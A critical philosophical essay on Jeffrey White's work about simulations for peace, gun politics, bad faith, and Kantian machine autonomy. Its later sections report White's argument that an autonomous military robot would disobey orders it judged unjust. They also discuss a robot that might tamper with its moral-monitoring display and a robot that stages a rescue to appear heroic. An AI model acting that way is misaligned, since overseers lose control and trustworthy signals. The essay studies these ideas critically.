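The 2019 paper opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. White observes that English-speaking readers may take this as a threat or as encouragement to an arms race. White cites the earlier essay for an alternative view of the future, in which countries use AI to find shared goals and peaceful ways to reach them. White also argues that healthy brains reduce uncertainty, and that a race towards machine warfare resembles a disease because it creates so much uncertainty.

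But a country may build weapons precisely because it is uncertain about its rivals. Each side's attempt to feel safer then makes the other less safe. Friston's principle might explain this behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect the countries to stop.

White's peaceful examples also have more mixed origins than he suggests. A US Air Force research office funded Tani's project on learning to predict uncertain sequences. That doesn't make the project a weapon, since armed forces fund plenty of basic science. But White treats the motives behind current research as evidence of where it will lead, and military funders may have motives other than peace. For example, a government that could simulate its rivals accurately might prefer to keep the simulation to itself.

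### Forecasts, values and conflicts of interest

Publishing a forecast can change what people do. If a simulation predicts a run on a bank, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause it. White wants forecasts to change behaviour so that people can avoid a predicted disaster. But the model then has to predict how people will respond to its forecast, and more than one forecast may prove correct if published.

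Suppose ten countries have signed a disarmament treaty, and each will comply if it expects at least six of the others to. A forecast that all ten will comply would come true if everyone believed it, and so would a forecast that none will. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer either one, and whoever publishes the forecast has some power to choose the future. This partly supports White, because a trusted simulation could bring about the better outcome, but it also makes it very important who runs the simulation.

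Whoever runs the simulations must also decide what counts as a good outcome. White would keep the simulations open to everyone and let philosophy help set the standards, for example by modelling the political systems that Aristotle described and comparing real governments with them. Openness would help people spot biases, but they could still disagree about what counts as one. The 2019 paper already builds in some values. White expects the platform to advise people to associate only with those who act to reduce uncertainty, and would call conduct that holds society together virtuous. But minimizing uncertainty does not guarantee the justice and personal freedom that White also wants, since a stable dictatorship can be very predictable.

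Better forecasts are least useful when people's interests conflict. Suppose each of the ten countries would gain most by secretly keeping its weapons while the others disarmed, and would also want weapons if the others kept theirs. Even if a perfect simulation showed them all that mutual disarmament is better than an arms race, each would still have a reason to cheat. They would need inspections, penalties or some other way to change the incentives. A simulation might help to design these, but someone would still have to enforce them.

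White can reply that extinction is in nobody's interest, and that Pereira's work shows how cooperation can become stable. The first point is true, but a leader may accept a small risk of extinction for a large advantage. Pereira's results are more helpful because they concern agents who are sometimes tempted not to cooperate, but they don't establish whether governments with nuclear weapons would behave like those agents.

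White's own account of politics makes this harder. He maintains that some powerful people have become very rich by keeping civilization at its present, dangerous level. If so, they may already understand where their choices lead, and they would have a reason to discredit a simulation that showed everyone else the way to peace.

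## The duties of citizens and philosophers, and the later papers on autonomy

White argues that ordinary citizens can't leave it to their governments to make the world safe, because some powerful people profit from a dangerous one. He makes this argument mainly against the psychologist Steven Pinker.

### Who could end civilization

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argues that violence has declined over the centuries, partly because states claimed a monopoly on the use of force. White treats the book as a case for disarming citizens and replies that the danger comes from states and corporations rather than citizens' guns, because states and corporations have the power to end civilization, which even Hitler never had. He argues that people with families and friends to care for would not build thousands of nuclear missiles or all shoot one another at once.

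This is a narrow reading of Pinker, whose book is mainly a history. A state can also claim the sole right to authorize force and still let people own guns, as the United States does. But White is right about the scale of states' weapons, although the essay's figure of 20,000 nuclear missiles is too high even for warheads. There were about 16,000 warheads in 2015, and there are about 12,000 now. Nine states own all of them, and the United States and Russia have almost 90%.

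Pinker and White could both be right, because killings can become rarer while the risk of a catastrophe grows. Suppose policing prevents 400,000 murders a year, and nuclear arsenals bring a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war that kills a billion people. The expected deaths from such a war are then a million a year, more than policing prevents. Yet any decade has a 99% chance of passing without such a war, so a count of the dead would usually show only the improvement.

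White's conclusion complicates the focus on states. He mentions there that "perhaps a single uniquely disaffected person" could bring about change on a huge scale. If one person with an engineered virus could do that, limits on what private citizens may own are not always a distraction.

White also makes two claims about guns that the argument about scale doesn't need. One, citing a 2012 newspaper report, is that violent crime in the United States falls as gun ownership rises. Two trends that move in opposite directions for a few years are poor evidence that one causes the other. In 2020, Americans bought guns in record numbers and murders rose by nearly 30%, but that doesn't prove that more guns cause more crime. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2004 that the available studies could not show whether laws letting people carry concealed guns raise or lower crime. Later research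 tends to support the view that these laws increase violent crime.

The other claim is that the Holocaust could not have happened if every Jew in Treblinka had had a gun. White says Hitler disarmed the citizens, but the German weapons law of 1938 relaxed the rules for most people. The Nazis did ban Jews from owning weapons that November. But Jews were less than 1% of Germany's population, and most victims of the Holocaust lived in countries the German army had conquered, including Poland, which had an army of about a million men and lost in five weeks.

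Jews who did get weapons fought bravely against hopeless odds. In the Warsaw ghetto in 1943, fighters with pistols, a few rifles and homemade bombs held out for about four weeks before the Germans burned the ghetto down. That August, prisoners at Treblinka took guns from the camp's armoury and a few hundred broke out, though the Germans caught and killed most of them. More guns might have saved more people, but they very probably would not have stopped a state that was defeating whole armies.

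### Bad faith

White thinks that citizens who hand responsibility for the future to the state are in what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith. People in bad faith hide their own freedom from themselves, for example by treating a choice as already settled by circumstances. These citizens make sure they can say they tried, and gamble that they will die before the peace ends. White had found no evidence of a deceiver behind the simulation, but thinks these citizens are their own deceivers.

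This is too hard on delegation, which becomes bad faith only when people treat it as the end of their responsibility. Someone who can't inspect a nuclear reactor isn't evading responsibility if they vote for a government that employs inspectors, read about the inspectors' record and complain when it is bad. White's own ideal of leadership requires something similar. He explains in a footnote that good leaders let people with the relevant expertise lead.

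White wants citizens to use their political voice, and objects to an attempt to remove civil disobedience from American history lessons. White agrees with John F. Kennedy that people who make peaceful change harder make violence more likely. Another footnote recalls a conversation with an influential scholar who supported a ban on autonomous weapons but would not recognize the political voice of people who defend gun rights. White asked who would be to blame if people shut out of decisions became desperate and turned violent. This argument is better than the one about crime rates because it concerns exclusion and would also apply to a group that wanted something other than guns.

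### What philosophers would do

Simulations would give this political voice something to work with, and White wants philosophers to help design them. They would describe the human condition in terms that a model can represent. White's theory that consciousness is the feeling of being in error is an attempt at this, because a robot's prediction error is something that researchers can measure. Philosophers would also supply standards for calibrating the models, starting with Aristotle's types of constitution:

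| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own good |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Polity | Democracy |

Comparing real governments with simulations of these might show that some states no longer deserve the names they use. (Aristotle's terms would change some names anyway, since "democracy" was his word for a defective form.)

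A modeller can easily count rulers, but the common good is hard to model. Suppose a small ruling party doubles everyone's income and jails its critics. It looks like an aristocracy if the modeller measures the common good by income, but like an oligarchy if the measure is people's chance to take part in politics. The modeller has to choose a measure before the simulation starts, and White does not propose one.

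White also imagines simulating a thousand generations to "confirm the long-standing philosophical suspicion" that societies do best when their members govern themselves. A simulation could support this only if it could also have counted against it, so the model would have to allow a well-run dictatorship to do best. It would also have to separate how long a society survives from how good it is, because a society might last a thousand generations and still be miserable to live in.

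The third task is to ask what a good life is and how to order the world to make it possible. White gives a substantive argument for this task. A simulation might predict that a policy will lengthen people's lives but reduce their freedom, but it can't determine whether they should accept that trade. The first two tasks are proposals, and White does not work through an example of either.

White suggests that we consult especially virtuous simulated people about our future, and replay some of them repeatedly in times of crisis. This raises a moral problem, because if these people were conscious, we would be using them as instruments. White's papers on machine autonomy are about whether anyone may create a mind for a purpose.

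### Papers that began before the essay

In a curriculum vitae, White (2023) lists two papers published in *AI & Society* in 2022 under the title "Autonomous Reboot", one on Aristotle and one on Kant. The work behind them is older than the essay, though they look like a sequel to it. *Autonomous Reboot*, the manuscript behind both papers, cites web pages consulted between January and March 2014. It does not cite the essay, which the journal received in February 2015.

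Both projects began even earlier. In *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*, White had said that the ultimate goal of research into computational intelligence was a fully autonomous machine that could act morally. The essay began as a talk connected with a 2012 conference in Italy on model-based reasoning. According to the curriculum vitae, White spoke there on modelling morality and on modelling non-violent social change. White gave three more talks on the prospects for fully autonomous machines in 2017.

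White's term "self-abduction" also connects the essay and the manuscript. In the manuscript it means, roughly, an agent's capacity to set the terms on which it makes both itself and its world. In the essay's acknowledgments, White describes the essay as setting out a collective limit on self-abduction. So he probably saw the essay as being about a civilization's version of the capacity that he examines in individual agents in the manuscript.

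### Tonkens's dilemma

The manuscript answers a challenge that Ryan Tonkens issued in 2009 to machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that behave ethically. An artificial moral agent is a machine that acts on moral grounds, and Tonkens asked whether anyone could build one that Kant would recognize. Such an agent would have to be rational and free. But a free agent can do wrong, and Tonkens thinks machine ethicists want a robot that never does.

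Tonkens's dilemma is that machine ethicists fail whether or not they can build a Kantian machine. If they can't, they are left with tools that always need human direction. If they can, Tonkens argues that they should not, for two reasons.

The first is that building one would break the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality. Kant stated it in several ways (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant's Moral Philosophy*), and Tonkens relies on two. One forbids treating anyone merely as a means, and people would build these machines to serve human ends. The other forbids acting on a principle one could not want everyone to follow, and Tonkens thinks it hypocritical to ask machines to obey rules that forbid their own creation. A machine that reasoned as Kant recommends would work this out and find its own existence "morally abhorrent".

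Tonkens's second reason is that a Kantian machine would be owed dignity, rights and equal membership in the moral community. He assumes machine ethicists do not want to grant these, and says that anyone who does must explain why.

### From Aristotle's city to Kant's kingdom

White starts with the word "autonomy", which combines the Greek words for "self" and "law". The Greeks first applied it to cities that lived under their own laws. Aristotle held that a human being is a political animal whose proper work is the administration of justice, and that someone who lives apart from law and justice is a "lover of war". White concludes that autonomy belonged first to communities, and to individuals only as members who contributed to them.

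Kant applied this idea to the individual. On White's reading, Kant's model of an autonomous person is a good king or queen who makes the laws and also lives under them. Kant imagined a "kingdom of ends", a community in which everyone makes laws for all and treats everyone else as an end. No such community exists, but people can help bring it about by acting as its members would. White therefore thinks that an autonomous agent, besides acting without supervision, identifies its own interests with those of the whole moral community.

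White answers Tonkens's second reason by pointing out that this description includes nothing about a human body. If dignity comes from the capacity to give oneself moral laws, a machine with that capacity has dignity, whether or not machine ethicists want to recognize it. White says requiring a natural birth as well would start to look like prejudice.

To answer the first reason, White turns to conscience, which Kant discusses more fully in his later works. In the passages White quotes, conscience acquits or condemns us for what we have done or plan to do, and our only duty towards it is to cultivate it. White infers that engineers do no wrong if they build the machine in good conscience and then let it live as an end in itself. The machine would then have no reason to loathe its own existence.

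This is a good reply to the charge of using the machine merely as a means. Parents sometimes have a child partly because they want help on the farm, and whether they wrong the child depends largely on how they treat it. But few engineers could afford to build an expensive machine and then let it refuse the work. White's condition also applies to whoever built our simulation, if there is one. By this standard, they were entitled to create us to solve their problems only if they also let us pursue ends of our own. Replaying a virtuous adviser in every crisis would hardly meet that condition.

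White also argues, following the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi's 1974 work on moral robots, that we may be required to build such machines. Versenyi reasoned that we ought to pursue moral ends, which are not the same as human ones. If we could further those ends by building moral robots, we would neglect one of our natural gifts by refusing. This proves less than White needs, because Kant thought we have a duty to develop our talents but left us a good deal of freedom over which ones. Someone who could build a moral robot might reasonably become a doctor instead.

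### A conscience with a display panel

White describes a mechanism for conscience that closely resembles error correction in the essay, except that its target is a moral ideal. A living thing maintains itself against disturbances and tends to move from strained states towards easier ones. A more complex agent can also imagine situations other than its present one and compare them. For a moral agent, the best of these is the kingdom of ends. The agent feels the gap between that ideal and its actual situation as tension, and acts to reduce it.

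It is unclear why the easiest state for an agent should be a just one, since tyrants can be very comfortable. White replies that an autonomous agent needs a world that supports autonomy, and so has a stake in everyone else's autonomy. But the citizens of ancient Athens needed only one another's freedom, and governed themselves for generations while owning slaves.

White hopes engineers could measure the tension. A light could turn from blue to red as the robot considered worse actions, and a number on its chest could show its moral performance. People could check a robot's intentions much more reliably than they can one another's. A robot that had proved itself, whose morality White describes as guaranteed, might be allowed to cover its panel.

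The panel would show only how closely the robot's plans matched its own ideal. White mentions a robot zealot, strongly drawn to some ideal state of affairs. Its light might stay blue while it did terrible things. To detect this, the engineers would need to know independently what the kingdom of ends required and be sure that the robot could not tamper with the display.

White recognises that behaviour alone does not establish moral autonomy. Suppose a cleaning robot stops work to rescue a neighbour's cat from a burning house. We might take this as a sign of moral autonomy, unless the robot had started the fire to look like a hero, in which case White calls it a "robotic psychopath".

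### Refusing to fire

Much of the manuscript is about war. According to Tonkens, a military robot could not withhold fire once it had received sound orders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a "moral governor", a program that keeps such a robot within set rules. White objects that an agent governed in this way isn't autonomous and so isn't moral, however well it follows the rules. In his view, an autonomous machine would disobey an order to fire if obeying served an injustice, as a good human soldier would.

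*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* reaches a similar conclusion from the same ethical tradition. It argues that people who fear autonomous machines tend to think of autonomy as freedom from all constraints, including ethical ones, when ethics is part of autonomy. This may be a good account of the word, but it offers limited reassurance, because a machine that ignored both its orders and morality would not count as autonomous in this sense but would be just as dangerous.

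White's treatment of armed citizens in the essay is consistent with his view of robots, because in both places he objects to force controlled only by a chain of command. A citizen with a gun decides whether to use it, while an obedient robot follows orders. Kant offers some support for this combination of views. In *Perpetual Peace*, he wanted standing armies to disappear in time, but he had no objection to citizens training voluntarily to defend their country. Individual judgment does not make private guns safe, however, since people may decide badly.

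The danger in the manuscript is therefore mostly obedience, with the robotic psychopath as an exception. White later addressed predictions of AI disaster more directly in *Artificial thinking and doomsday projections*, a November 2023 editorial on trust, ethics and safety written with Dietrich Brandt, Jan Soeffner and Larry Stapleton. White had also predicted in the manuscript that robots would soon have a religion, and returned to that theme in a 2023 talk on religious thinking in natural and artificial systems.

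### Lassiter's objection

In a reply to White in the same journal, the philosopher Charles Lassiter argues that White is committed to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Lassiter thinks there is good reason to resist this view, and he draws on research that treats thinking as something a whole body does in its surroundings.

Lassiter's description seems fair, so this objection seems to apply to White even though the manuscript draws heavily on biologists and neuroscientists who study living bodies. It describes cells that make their own membranes, and feelings that begin in the state of the body. White uses this material to find a pattern that a machine could share, and then says that the "mode of embodiment is beside the point", which is a functionalist conclusion.

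Lassiter's alternative comes from P. F. Strawson, who studied the attitudes we take towards people we hold responsible, such as resentment and gratitude. Lassiter counts a machine as autonomous when we, the members of the moral community, respond to its actions with attitudes like these. The advantage is that nobody needs to look inside the machine or settle what it is made of.

White's list of publications up to 2023 includes no separate reply to Lassiter, but the manuscript contains material for one. The robot that starts a fire and rescues the cat would earn our gratitude until we found out that it had started the fire. White also points out that colonial powers refused to recognize the moral status of the peoples they ruled. Those peoples were still autonomous, so autonomy can't depend simply on how a community responds. Lassiter could say that only appropriate responses count, but he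 would then have to explain what makes a response appropriate, and that explanation might depend on facts about the agent.

Lassiter aims his objection at the papers on autonomy, but it also affects the essay. Bostrom's argument assumes that a computer could be conscious, and White's needs something similar. If minds depend on living bodies, that assumption may be false, and even a very large number of simulations might contain no conscious beings. White could answer that a realistic simulation would include bodies and their surroundings, but a simulated metabolism might not do for a mind what a real one does. In the essay, White admits that today's robots are not built up from self-transforming molecules as we are, and he treats this as a problem for materials science and information technology.
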